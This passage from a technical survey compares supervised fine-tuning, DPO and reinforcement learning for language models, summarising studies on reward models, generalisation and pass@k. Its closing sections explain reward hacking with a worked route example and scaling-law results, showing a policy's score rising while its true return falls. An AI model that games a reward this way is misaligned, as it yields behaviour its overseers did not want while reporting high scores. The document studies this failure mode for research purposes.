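
### The summarisation experiments

To find out which assumption fails in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained openly available Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. They first fine-tuned each model on about 117,000 example summaries. The next stage used about 93,000 pairs of summaries labelled with human preferences. The reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy and trained on the same pairs.

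They also used the same optimiser for both methods. They trained one policy with DPO on the human comparisons. For the two-stage method, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and they trained the policy with DPO on the best and worst of each 25. The settings and number of training steps were the same, so only the training pairs differed. The two-stage method is a simple form of reinforcement learning, since the policy generated its samples in one batch rather than continually as it improved.

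GPT-4o judged the resulting summaries, and the two-stage method won 10 to 12 percentage points more often. A policy already trained with DPO also improved after a round with the reward model, although the reward model was trained only on the comparisons that DPO had used. The improvement also appeared in the training objective, so it wasn't just a quirk of GPT-4o's judgement.

Swamy and colleagues considered five other explanations before proposing their own:

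| Possible explanation | Evidence that it isn't the whole story |
|---|---|
| Fresh samples are valuable in themselves | The reward model labels them, so they carry no new human preferences |
| DPO is worse at keeping the policy near the reference | Both methods used the same penalty, and in earlier work an added KL penalty didn't fully close the gap |
| More examples make the optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the two-stage training set barely changed the win rate |
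| Reward models make better use of varied data | The reward model still improved the DPO policy when all comparisons came from one model's summaries |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers | They were already more accurate on familiar kinds of answers, which also needs explaining |

The evidence in these rows is uneven. The case against fresh samples is an argument from information theory, with no experiment that isolates their effect. The test with less varied data gave a mixed result. When the two-stage method started from the SFT model instead of the DPO policy, it only roughly matched DPO, so the source of the comparisons matters. Swamy and colleagues say they can't conclusively rule out a contribution from any of these factors.

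### Judging may be simpler than producing

The last row of the table led to their own explanation. They trained the same network to predict human preferences in three ways: as an ordinary reward model, as a policy whose score for an answer is the log-probability of its tokens, and as a DPO policy. The ordinary reward model was the most accurate on held-out comparisons, followed by the log-probability policy and then the DPO policy. The ranking was the same when they used each model to pick the best of many sampled summaries.

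Swamy and colleagues propose that for many tasks, the function needed to judge outputs well is simpler than the function needed to produce good ones. This difference is called the generation–verification gap. We can calculate the gap for a maze, one of their examples. Suppose a maze has 100 cells and we know its walls, but not which cell is the goal. There are then only 100 possible reward functions. A policy chooses one of four directions in every cell, so there are $4^{100}$ policies, or about $10^{60}$. If every goal has a single shortest route from each cell, it has one optimal policy, so only 100 of these policies are optimal for some goal. The data needed usually grows with the natural logarithm of the number of candidates, which is about 4.6 for the reward functions and 139 for the policies. Learning the reward first leaves 100 policies to consider, and reinforcement learning can find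 the right one without more human data.

Language models complicate this argument because the reward model and the policy are usually networks of the same size, so there are about as many possible reward models as possible policies. The argument therefore also requires that training favours simple functions and learns them from fewer examples. Other research suggests that neural networks behave this way, though researchers disagree about why.

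Given that assumption, a further theorem shows that if the second stage loses nothing, the two-stage method gives the same result as direct training restricted to policies that are optimal for some simple reward. Nobody has a practical way to impose this restriction directly, but reinforcement learning imposes it indirectly. In the version published at ICLR 2026, Swamy and colleagues conclude that the two-stage method needs less data because it searches fewer policies.

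Deriving a policy from a reward is also much harder than deriving a reward from a policy. A reward model scores a complete answer, but a policy has to choose the first word according to how all possible continuations might turn out, which requires solving a planning problem. DPO avoids a separate planning stage, but it has to learn the result of that planning from the comparisons.

### Removing the difference

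If this explanation is right, the advantage should shrink when judging is as hard as producing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways.

They first asked for two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. The two-stage method now improved the win rate by at most about 1 percentage point. This fits the prediction, although two-word summaries may simply leave less room for improvement. GPT-4o also supplied the comparisons for this test, because no human ones existed.

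They then replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a reference summary written by a person. To score summaries by this measure, a model would have to store the reference for each post, and any model that had stored it could copy it out. The reward model did not improve the results here. An extra pass of DPO raised the ROUGE-L score slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

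Comparing reward models of different sizes gave further support. For ordinary summaries, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best sample almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better, so judging these summaries apparently didn't require a large network.

If the explanation is right, the advantage should also disappear with unlimited comparisons, because enough data would determine the right policy directly. Swamy and colleagues found about the same gap whether they used a small fraction of their comparisons or all of them. They think their data set was still far too small to show the effect. They may be right, but the prediction remains untested. They rank their hypothesis above the others because it survived all of their tests, but they did not measure the complexity of the networks themselves.

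### Limits of the explanation

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a policy can learn to judge correct answers without learning to generate them, so the need to generate doesn't explain why policies judge less accurately than reward models. For example, a policy can rank a correct answer with probability $10^{-9}$ above a wrong one with probability $10^{-10}$ while almost never generating either.

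The paper tests this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips that visit every point in a network exactly once. They are easy to check but widely believed to be hard to find. Language models trained as policies learned to recognise valid cycles accurately without being able to produce them. The lower accuracy that Swamy and colleagues measured for policies may therefore have another cause. Reinforcement learning could still help such a policy learn to produce the good answers it can already recognise.

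The gap between judging and producing also varies by task. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) tests for it in creative writing by letting a model choose the best of several stories it has written. The chosen stories were better than single attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for Qwen3-8B than for the smaller Qwen3-4B. Training with the model's own judgements as the reward then produced stories that people preferred to those of Qwen3-4B 70.5% of the time. On factual questions the evidence is mixed. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports a robust gap for invented facts, but only within a certain range of exposure in training. It also cites one study that found no gap for Qwen-2 on a set of factual questions and another, on a different kind of task, in which models were better at producing than at judging.

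### When the reward model and the policy don't match

The equivalence theorems assume that the policy and reward classes match, and a mismatch can favour either method. Suppose the quick route is better by 6 on dry days, which are 40% of all days, and the slow route is better by 3 on wet days. A policy that can't take the weather into account has to use the same mixture of routes every day. Judges who see the weather prefer the quick route in about 43% of comparisons, since each comparison records only one preference, however large the advantage. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that takes each route half the time, DPO produces a policy that takes the quick route 43% of the time. A reward model that includes the weather recovers the sizes of the differences. The quick route is better by $0.4 \times 6 - 0.6 \times 3 = 0.6$ on average, and a policy trained against this reward takes it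 65% of the time.

If instead the policy can use the weather but the reward model can't, direct training does better. A policy trained with DPO can learn to take the quick route on dry days and the slow one on wet days, but the reward model gives the same scores in all weather.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) proves results of this kind and finds the same pattern in experiments on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset comparing the safety of answers. Training through a reward model did better when the policy class was too restricted, and DPO did better when the reward model was too simple. The paper also proves that learning a reward can take fewer comparisons than DPO. In its experiments, reward learning outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the number of comparisons fell. This supports the idea that rewards are easier to learn, although Swamy and colleagues found a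 roughly constant gap in their data.

### A small set of rewards instead of a small set of demonstrators

A simpler function can also help when the only data are demonstrations. The cloning bound from Foster and colleagues assumes that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a limited set $\Pi$. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) instead assume that the true reward belongs to a limited set $\mathcal{R}$, and allow the demonstrator to follow any policy. For mathematics problems, this means limiting the possible criteria for a correct solution, without modelling how particular students write. When the demonstrator is optimal, this assumption is strictly weaker than the one in the cloning bound.

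In their simplest example, every answer to every question is correct, so a learner gets the full reward without any data, but it still can't clone the demonstrator. Suppose there are $2N$ equally likely questions with two possible answers each, and the demonstrator has an arbitrary fixed answer to each one. After $N$ demonstrations, at least half of the questions are unseen, and the learner can only guess the demonstrator's answers to them. It therefore disagrees with the demonstrator at least a quarter of the time on average. For any number of demonstrations, a large enough set of questions causes the same problem.

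Maximum likelihood training can also produce a policy that earns little reward. Suppose ten answers to a question are correct under one theory, eleven are correct under another, and only one is correct under both. The second theory is true, and the demonstrator always gives the shared answer. There are two candidate policies, one for each theory, and each chooses evenly among the answers that are correct under its theory. The first policy gives the demonstrated answer with probability 1/10 and the second with probability 1/11, so maximum likelihood selects the first however many demonstrations there are. That policy is right only 10% of the time, although always giving the shared answer would be right under both theories. The failure arises because neither candidate matches the demonstrator, so the example doesn't show how SFT usually turns out.

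Joshi and colleagues propose an algorithm that looks for answers that do well under many possible rewards. In the simple case where answers are either right or wrong and the demonstrator is always right, it works as follows:

1. Give every reward in $\mathcal{R}$ a weight of 1.
2. For each question, give the answer with the most total weight among the rewards that accept it.
3. After seeing the demonstrated answer, discard every reward that rejects it.
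4. Double the weight of every remaining reward that rejects the learner's own answer.

The learner makes at most $\log_2 |\mathcal{R}|$ mistakes, even though it gets no feedback on whether its own answers are right. Its answer always has at least as much weight as the demonstrated one, so step 3 removes at least as much weight as step 4 adds. The total weight therefore never exceeds its starting value, $|\mathcal{R}|$. The true reward stays in the set, and its weight doubles with every mistake, so $2^M \le |\mathcal{R}|$ after $M$ mistakes. With 1,000 possible rewards, the learner makes at most nine mistakes, whereas the guarantee for a simple majority vote allows up to 999. A modified learner that may give nine answers to each question, and needs only one to be right, makes at most three mistakes.

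Unlike standard inverse reinforcement learning, the algorithm doesn't need to identify the true reward, but it stores a weight for every possible reward. A reward network with a billion 32-bit parameters could represent up to $2^{32 \text{ billion}}$ functions, so the algorithm as it stands can't run on a language model. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether a practical approximation would do better than SFT.

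A softer version of the update handles rewards between 0 and 1 and demonstrators who make mistakes. If $\Delta$ is an upper limit on how far the demonstrator's average reward falls short of the best possible, then up to constants and with high probability,

$$J(\pi_D) - J(\hat\pi) \le \sqrt{\frac{\Delta \log |\mathcal{R}|}{N}} + \frac{\log |\mathcal{R}|}{N},$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy. The number of possible answers doesn't appear. For an optimal demonstrator, $\Delta = 0$ and the learner approaches the best possible reward. For a suboptimal one, learning is slower and the guarantee reaches only the demonstrator's level.

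The two-route driver shows why the guarantee goes no further. Suppose $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward and its reverse, in which the slow route earns 10 and the quick route 4. The learner must take the quick route at least 20% of the time to match the driver's 5.2 under the true reward, and the slow route at least 80% of the time to match his 8.8 under the reverse, so only an exact clone does both. To do better than the driver, the learner would need a ranking or an outcome that rules out the reversed reward.

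## Imitation and reinforcement learning in language models

For language models, the score usually comes from a learned reward model or a verifier. Only experiments with a learned reward model test reward models directly. Experiments with a verifier can support claim 4, that training against a score leads to better behaviour, but they can't show whether a learned reward model would have ranked the answers correctly.

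### Summaries that people preferred to the demonstrations

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used a learned reward model to train language models to summarise Reddit posts. They kept about 123,000 posts whose writers had included summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, and first fine-tuned their models to imitate these demonstrations. They expected imitation to fall short because the cloning loss doesn't distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as a different choice of synonym.

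Paid labellers then made about 65,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries. The researchers fitted a reward model to these comparisons and trained the policy against it with PPO and a KL penalty. Labellers then chose between each model's summary and the one written by the post's author. They preferred the summaries of a reward-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time, and those of an SFT model ten times as large 43% of the time.

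A model exactly as good as the Reddit authors would score 50%, so the SFT model was slightly worse than its demonstrators, which fits claim 1. The researchers sampled from every model at a temperature of zero, so the SFT model already had the benefit of the "vote" that let some chess models beat the players they copied. It still scored below 50%.

The reward-trained models wrote longer summaries, which accounted for about a third of the gap between the two methods for models with 6.7 billion parameters. Labellers still preferred the larger reward-trained model's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time after a correction for length.

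Stiennon and colleagues also tested whether an SFT model's probabilities could identify the better of two summaries. When both summaries came from reward-trained models, labellers preferred the one with the higher probability no more than 50% of the time. The reward models' rankings matched the labellers' choices 62% of the time. This is modest, but it shows that a learned reward model can still rank answers that are mostly better than the demonstrations, when the SFT model's probabilities no longer help.

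On news articles, a T5 model fine-tuned to imitate reference summaries and sampled at low temperature did produce better summaries than those references. But the references were a low standard, since labellers preferred even the first three sentences of the article to them. The larger reward-trained model, which had learned only from Reddit posts, did almost as well on news as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries.

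The experiment shows that a learned reward model can train a policy to outperform the demonstrators it first imitated, as long as the KL penalty keeps the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors. It doesn't show that money is better spent on comparisons than on demonstrations. The comparisons took thousands of hours of labellers' time, and the researchers could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations as well. A policy cloned from carefully written summaries might have scored well above 43%.

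### Changing the rules after training

Much of the more recent evidence comes from studies that use verifiers. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a task's rules change after training. In their card game, GeneralPoints, the model must combine the numbers on four cards, using each once, to make 24. With 2, 3, 4 and a jack, one answer is 10 × 3 − 4 − 2 if the jack counts as 10. If it counts as 11, the same expression gives 27, and the model needs another, such as (11 + 4 − 3) × 2. The prompt always states the values of the face cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test.

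Their other task, V-IRL, involves following written directions through real city streets. The model chose compass directions such as "northeast" during training and had to use relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test. Both tasks had a text version and a version with images. In the image versions, the researchers also tested changes in appearance by training on black playing cards and testing on red ones, and by training on routes in New York and testing on routes in other cities.

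They began by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on demonstrations. From the same checkpoint, they then either continued with SFT or switched to PPO, using equal amounts of computation. The verifier returned a score and a short text response to each answer, and the model could then try again. These are the results under the changed conditions, in per cent:

| Task | Change in the test | Starting model | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
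|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | New card values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | New card values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | New direction words | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | New direction words | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards, images | New card colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation, images | New cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

For navigation with new direction words, the figures are the share of individual steps that were correct. Under the original conditions, SFT generally did well too, except in the card game with images, where it never matched reinforcement learning, even in ten further runs with different settings.

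The table supports "SFT memorizes" more consistently than "RL generalizes". With new card values, reinforcement learning gained only 3 to 3.5 points, and most of the difference between the methods came from the decline under SFT. The gain in the text card game also depended on how often the model could check its answer and try again, rising from about 0.5 points with one verification step to 6 points with ten.

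The starting model could probably already follow rules given in the prompt to some extent, and SFT probably destroyed this ability while reinforcement learning preserved it. In the text version of navigation, the starting model already got 80.8% of steps right with the new direction words. The verifier can't have taught the model to read the rules, because a model that always counted a jack as 10 would have received full reward during training. Such a model would also have fitted every demonstration.

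SFT was still necessary at the start. When Chu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the original Llama model on the text card game, every run failed. The model wrote long, rambling responses, and the verifier couldn't extract an answer from them, so there was nothing to reward. They note that this depends on the model, since DeepSeek-R1's developers had found that reinforcement learning could work without SFT. But too much SFT caused the more serious kind of lock-in. When reinforcement learning started from an over-trained checkpoint, it could not restore performance under the new rules, because the model kept applying the old rule.

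### Fixed prompts as an alternative explanation

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, argue that the training data caused the failure, not the cloning loss. They used GeneralPoints and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A program can check success in both. They first reproduced the earlier result. When models trained to answer "up", "down", "left" and "right" had to use numbers instead, their success rate usually rose briefly during SFT and then fell almost to zero.

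To find out why, the researchers built "fake" versions of the tasks, in which the prompt told the model to answer with numbers but the program accepted only the original words. In Sokoban, the models succeeded about as often in the fake version as under the original rules. They could still solve the puzzles, but had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed in training.

To fix this, Lin and colleagues varied that part. In each Sokoban example, they replaced the four action names with random words and explained their meanings in the prompt. For GeneralPoints, they used many different values for the face cards. This greatly improved performance on instructions the models had not seen and changed it little under the original conditions. Success fell sharply in the fake versions, as expected if the models were now using the instructions.

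Varied prompts alone did not prepare the models for harder problems, such as larger boards, two boxes instead of one, or five cards instead of four. Training on demonstrations that included written reasoning helped with these. With both varied prompts and written reasoning, SFT matched or beat the reinforcement learning baselines on these two tasks.

However, the reasoning came from Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning on each training task. The researchers sampled 16 answers per problem from this model and kept only the correct ones. A verifier was therefore used both to train the demonstrator and to select its demonstrations. The experiment shows that SFT on good, varied demonstrations can copy abilities that generalise, but it does not show that imitation could have produced those abilities without reinforcement learning. This fits claim 1, since a better demonstrator gives cloning a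 better target.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that use both images and text, also looks for an explanation in the data. It proposes filtering the examples used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and notes that for relatively small models, imitating another model's answers can produce better reasoning than reinforcement learning.

The data may not be the whole explanation, because the cloning loss also treats equally good answers differently. Jiang and colleagues show that the SFT gradient is the same as a policy gradient with the reward

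$$\frac{\mathbb{1}[y = y_D]}{\pi(y \mid x)},$$

where $y_D$ is the demonstrated answer. If the demonstration is 10 × 3 − 4 − 2, then 3 × 10 − 4 − 2 gets a reward of zero, although a verifier would accept both. The division by $\pi(y \mid x)$ is another way to see why surprising demonstrations change the policy most. One method in their survey multiplies each token's loss by the model's probability for that token, which offsets this effect. The drawback is that the model then learns little from demonstrations it finds very unlikely, and these may be the ones with the most to teach it.

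### Many attempts at the same problem

Reinforcement learning usually raises a language model's success rate, but this might only mean that the model more often gives correct answers it could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, which Kang and colleagues also used. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its pass@k for that problem is $1 - (1-p)^k$.

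Suppose a test has two problems. The base model, before reinforcement learning, solves problem A on 20% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After training, it solves A on 90% of attempts and never solves B. Averaging the two problems gives the following scores:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

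The trained model is about four times as successful as the base model with one attempt, but the base model solves nearly twice as many problems with 100 attempts, because training removed the base model's rare solution to B.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images, with models trained on rewards from verifiers. The models were mostly from the Qwen2.5 family and had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better when given few attempts, but the base models overtook them at some point in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the largest base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. As training progressed, the success rate rose with one attempt but fell with 256.

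With hundreds of attempts, a model could guess the right number by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, a much harder competition, the figures were 5 out of 6 for the base model, leaving out one ambiguous case, and 4 out of 6 for the trained model. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the results in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

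They also report that the base models already assigned reasonable probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, and all left a large gap between the trained model's success rate with one attempt and the base model's with 256. So training did not even make all of the base model's occasional successes reliable. Imitating a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, could enable a model to solve problems it previously could not.

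These findings limit claim 4 but don't refute it. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the success rate with one attempt is the average return $J(\pi)$, and reinforcement learning clearly raised it. For someone who can't check the answers, a model that is usually right is far more useful than one that is right once in 200 attempts. The findings count against the stronger idea that scoring lets a language model find solutions it could not have found before. They also reverse the usual contrast between the two methods, because here imitation added new solutions and reinforcement learning mainly made existing ones more frequent.

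The theory predicts this for problems where every sampled answer is wrong. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these are the problems where the model most needs new ways of reasoning. To get past the limit, it proposes a curriculum that selects and orders training problems to help the model progress.

### Starting from an earlier model

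The effect may also depend on what the model learned before reinforcement learning. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, saving checkpoints during training. They applied reinforcement learning, SFT, or SFT followed by reinforcement learning to these checkpoints. A verifier compared the final answer with the correct one, and the score also included a reward for using the right format.

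After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised the model's single-attempt success rate on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. Success with 32 attempts also rose substantially. From 10 billion tokens onwards, reinforcement learning alone did about as well as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, even though the model trained with reinforcement learning alone was shown no worked solutions after pretraining. However, some runs on the earliest checkpoints failed to improve, and the reported results exclude them.

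When SFT came first, the later reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate with one attempt per question but slightly lowered it with 32 attempts. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the preceding SFT causes the narrowing, not reinforcement learning itself. They argue that SFT has already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so reinforcement learning refines these instead of searching for others.

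This can't fully account for the results of Yue and colleagues, who applied reinforcement learning to base models without SFT first in all their mathematics experiments and still found narrowing. They also used many more attempts per problem, and the base models often overtook the trained ones only after more than 32 attempts. Reinforcement learning could therefore improve results at 32 attempts and still worsen them at 256. Another possibility is that fully trained base models have seen many worked solutions during pretraining, which would make them more like the small model after SFT.

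How reinforcement learning compared with imitation depended on the number of demonstrations. The training set averaged about 23 correct solutions per problem. When SFT used one solution per problem, reinforcement learning was better if each model had one attempt at a problem, and about equal if each had 8 or 32. When SFT used all the solutions, it was better than reinforcement learning if each model had 8 or 32 attempts. Varied demonstrations can therefore improve coverage more than reinforcement learning does, although few tasks have 23 good solutions for every problem.

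On harder mathematics, reinforcement learning did worse than SFT until the researchers added 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to pretraining. A model with four times as many parameters scored higher after reinforcement learning, but its gain from reinforcement learning was no larger. SFT also lowered average scores on six benchmarks unrelated to mathematics by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged, which supports the idea that SFT can destroy existing abilities.

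Bansal and colleagues also combined the methods by averaging an SFT update and a reinforcement learning update at every step. Among methods that used one demonstration per problem, this gave the best results with 32 attempts. It also preserved the model's other abilities, but it lowered the success rate with one attempt.

### Combining skills the model already has

A model may be able to carry out every step of a solution without ever having produced the whole solution. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan and colleagues trained language models on individual functions but withheld their combinations. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the functions, and the skill transferred to new settings. A model may therefore be able to acquire a new ability by combining old ones, much as a robot can make a perfect ten-step run that no demonstrator made.

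In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) studied when this works, using two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Starting with 48213, F gives 82134, and G then gives 12134. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. The reward came from a verifier that checked every intermediate result and the final answer.

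Qu first used supervised training to create models with different amounts of preparation, then gave each of them the same reinforcement learning. The table shows success with one attempt on new problems, in per cent, before and after reinforcement learning:

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
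| F and G, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

All three models in the second row performed F and G almost perfectly when asked for one at a time, but two of them gained nothing from reinforcement learning because they never produced a complete solution and so never received a reward. According to its training logs, the third model, Gemma, solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and these rare successes were apparently enough for it to start learning.

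Training on just 100 combined examples made reinforcement learning effective for the other two models. For Qwen2.5 trained on 300 examples, reinforcement learning also raised success with 64 attempts from 53% to 97%. Here imitation provided the first successes, and reinforcement learning made them far more frequent and extended them to problems the model had not solved in 64 attempts.

Qu suggests that the findings conflict because the models had different abilities before reinforcement learning. If a model already produces complete solutions fairly often, reinforcement learning mostly makes it more reliable, as in the results of Yue and colleagues. If it rarely produces them but has the separate skills, reinforcement learning can extend what it can do, provided that at least a few attempts succeed. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from small models and an artificial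 task. Qu also acknowledges that the experiments don't show whether measuring the separate skills improves predictions beyond measuring how often the model solves whole problems.

### Exploring with strategies

Language agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, face the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) addresses it by changing how the agent generates its attempts. Simply sampling actions at a higher temperature tends to produce attempts that differ only in minor details. For example, an agent operating a phone may tap slightly different points on the same wrong button.

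In this method, the agent first writes a short strategy, sampled at a high temperature, then chooses its action at a lower one, so the strategies vary but the actions remain sensible. During training, the agent sometimes sees a strategy that failed on the same task and is told to criticise it and propose a different one. At other times it sees a successful strategy as inspiration. The reward depends only on whether the agent completes the task, such as writing a program that passes its tests, so there is no learned reward model.

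On difficult programming problems, the base model solved 69% of the training problems at least once in 2,048 attempts. Ordinary GRPO and the other methods did not pass this ceiling, and the best of them reached 64% with a single attempt. The new method reached 73%. It also passed the base model's ceiling with a single attempt on simulated household tasks. With the phone and with a set of simulated apps, it did so only when the trained agent was allowed several attempts. The improvement carried over to unseen tasks, where the success rates with one attempt, in per cent, were as follows:

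| Task | Base model | GRPO | Strategy-guided exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13.5 | 22.0 | 29.2 |
| Using a phone | 16.7 | 21.9 | 36.7 |
| Household tasks | 42.6 | 46.0 | 60.8 |
| Using simulated apps | 47.8 | 49.3 | 66.6 |

This is the clearest evidence here that reinforcement learning can take a language model beyond what its base model achieves even with many attempts. It also suggests that the ceiling depends partly on how researchers sample from the base model. The untrained model succeeded more often with 16 attempts when its strategies were sampled at a high temperature and the rest of its output at a lower one, so some of the apparently new solutions may already have been within its reach. In the programming task, the agent also got information from failed attempts, because it could see error messages and the results of failed tests. The method still depends on the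 base model's ability to plan. With a 600-million-parameter model, success stayed close to zero and the strategies barely helped.

### Learning from an expert's failures and successes

Agents can also learn from failed demonstrations, because an expert that fails a long task may still have done much of it correctly. When buying something online, for instance, it might find the right product and then choose the wrong size. Keeping only successful runs would discard the good search along with the mistake. *Exploring Expert Failures* (2025) instead recovers useful actions from failed expert runs and trains the agent on them. Like offline reinforcement learning on the two road trips, this method can use the good part of a poor run. It judges success by the task itself, without a learned reward model.

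Such correction may be unnecessary when the demonstrator is strong enough. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) includes an experiment on bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average payoffs. The player has to try each option often enough to learn its value without wasting too many turns on poor ones. A language model that cloned the choices of a strong bandit algorithm, without using the task's own reward, matched that algorithm's performance. The algorithm already balanced trying new options against repeating good ones, so the model could learn from its choices how to explore as well as which options to prefer.

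## Errors in the reward model and the case for staying close to imitation

A reward model is most useful when it leads a policy to good behaviour that nobody demonstrated, but it has also been tested least on such behaviour. Its scores for behaviour unlike any in its training comparisons are extrapolations and can be badly wrong. For example, T-REX's reward model favoured endless rallies in Pong.

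### A third route to the shop

Suppose a third route to the shop ends at a closed bridge and has a true return of 0. The driver knows about the bridge and never goes that way. We record 100 of his trips, 80 slow and 20 quick, and clone him with the formula from posterior behavioural cloning, $(n(s,a)+1)/(n(s)+A)$. With three routes, the clone takes the slow route with probability 0.79, the quick route with probability 0.2 and the third with probability 1/103, or about 0.01.

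The reward model scores the first two routes correctly, at 4 and 10, but gives the third a score of 12, perhaps because it looks shortest on the map. This error is hard to notice before training. If judges compare random pairs of the clone's trips, only about 2% of the pairs include the third route. The reward model correctly ranks about 94% of the pairs that contain two different routes. Its average overestimate across the clone's trips is only 0.12.

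The formula for the KL-penalised optimum then shows what happens as we weaken the penalty:

| Penalty strength β | Slow | Quick | Third | Average score | Average true return | KL divergence from the clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone, before training | 79% | 20% | 1% | 5.3 | 5.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 52.5% | 44.2% | 3.3% | 6.9 | 6.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 14.8% | 75.0% | 10.2% | 9.3 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.7% | 72.5% | 26.8% | 10.5 | 7.3 | 1.8 |
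| 0.5 | 0.0% | 26.8% | 73.2% | 11.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 |

The score rises all the way down the table, but the true return peaks at about 8.2, near $\beta = 1.7$, and falls to about half the driver's own average by $\beta = 0.5$. This fall in true return while the score keeps rising is over-optimisation. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy earns a high score through behaviour that the score overrates.

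The reward model is the same in every row, but its accuracy depends on which trips we test it on. At $\beta = 0.5$, almost every pair with two different routes compares the quick route with the third, and the reward model gets all of those comparisons wrong. Testing it on the clone's trips would not have revealed this.

Best-of-N sampling has the same problem, even though it leaves the policy unchanged. Choosing the highest-scoring of 12 routes sampled from the clone gives an average true return of 8.5. Choosing from 100 gives 3.7, because the samples then usually include the third route.

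If the score of 12 had been correct, the policy at $\beta = 0.5$ would average 11.5, more than the driver could get from any route he takes. The same training would then have produced a real improvement instead of exploiting an error. The scores and the clone's probabilities are the same whether or not the 12 is correct, so we need new information, such as a trip along the third route, to find out.

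### How the true score rises and falls

Plotting a language model's true return against the amount of optimisation would take a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then fitted smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to those labels. Finally, they took a GPT-3 model already fine-tuned with SFT, optimised it against each proxy, and tracked its gold score.

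The gold score first rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the change in the gold score for Best-of-N sampling and for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{BoN}(d) = d\,(k_1 - k_2\, d), \qquad R_{RL}(d) = d\,(k_1 - k_2 \log d).$$

The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ differ between the two methods and between reward models. A larger $k_2$ means an earlier and steeper fall. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at $d = k_1/(2k_2)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. In the second, it returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The second formula can't be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinite slope.

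Gao and colleagues chose the Best-of-N formula from experiments with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it held when they tested it with up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence than Best-of-N sampling for the same gain, so a given KL divergence doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

Larger proxies had a smaller $k_2$, so they withstood more optimisation. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons made a substantial difference, but training on the same ones four times had no effect. A larger policy gained less from training because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

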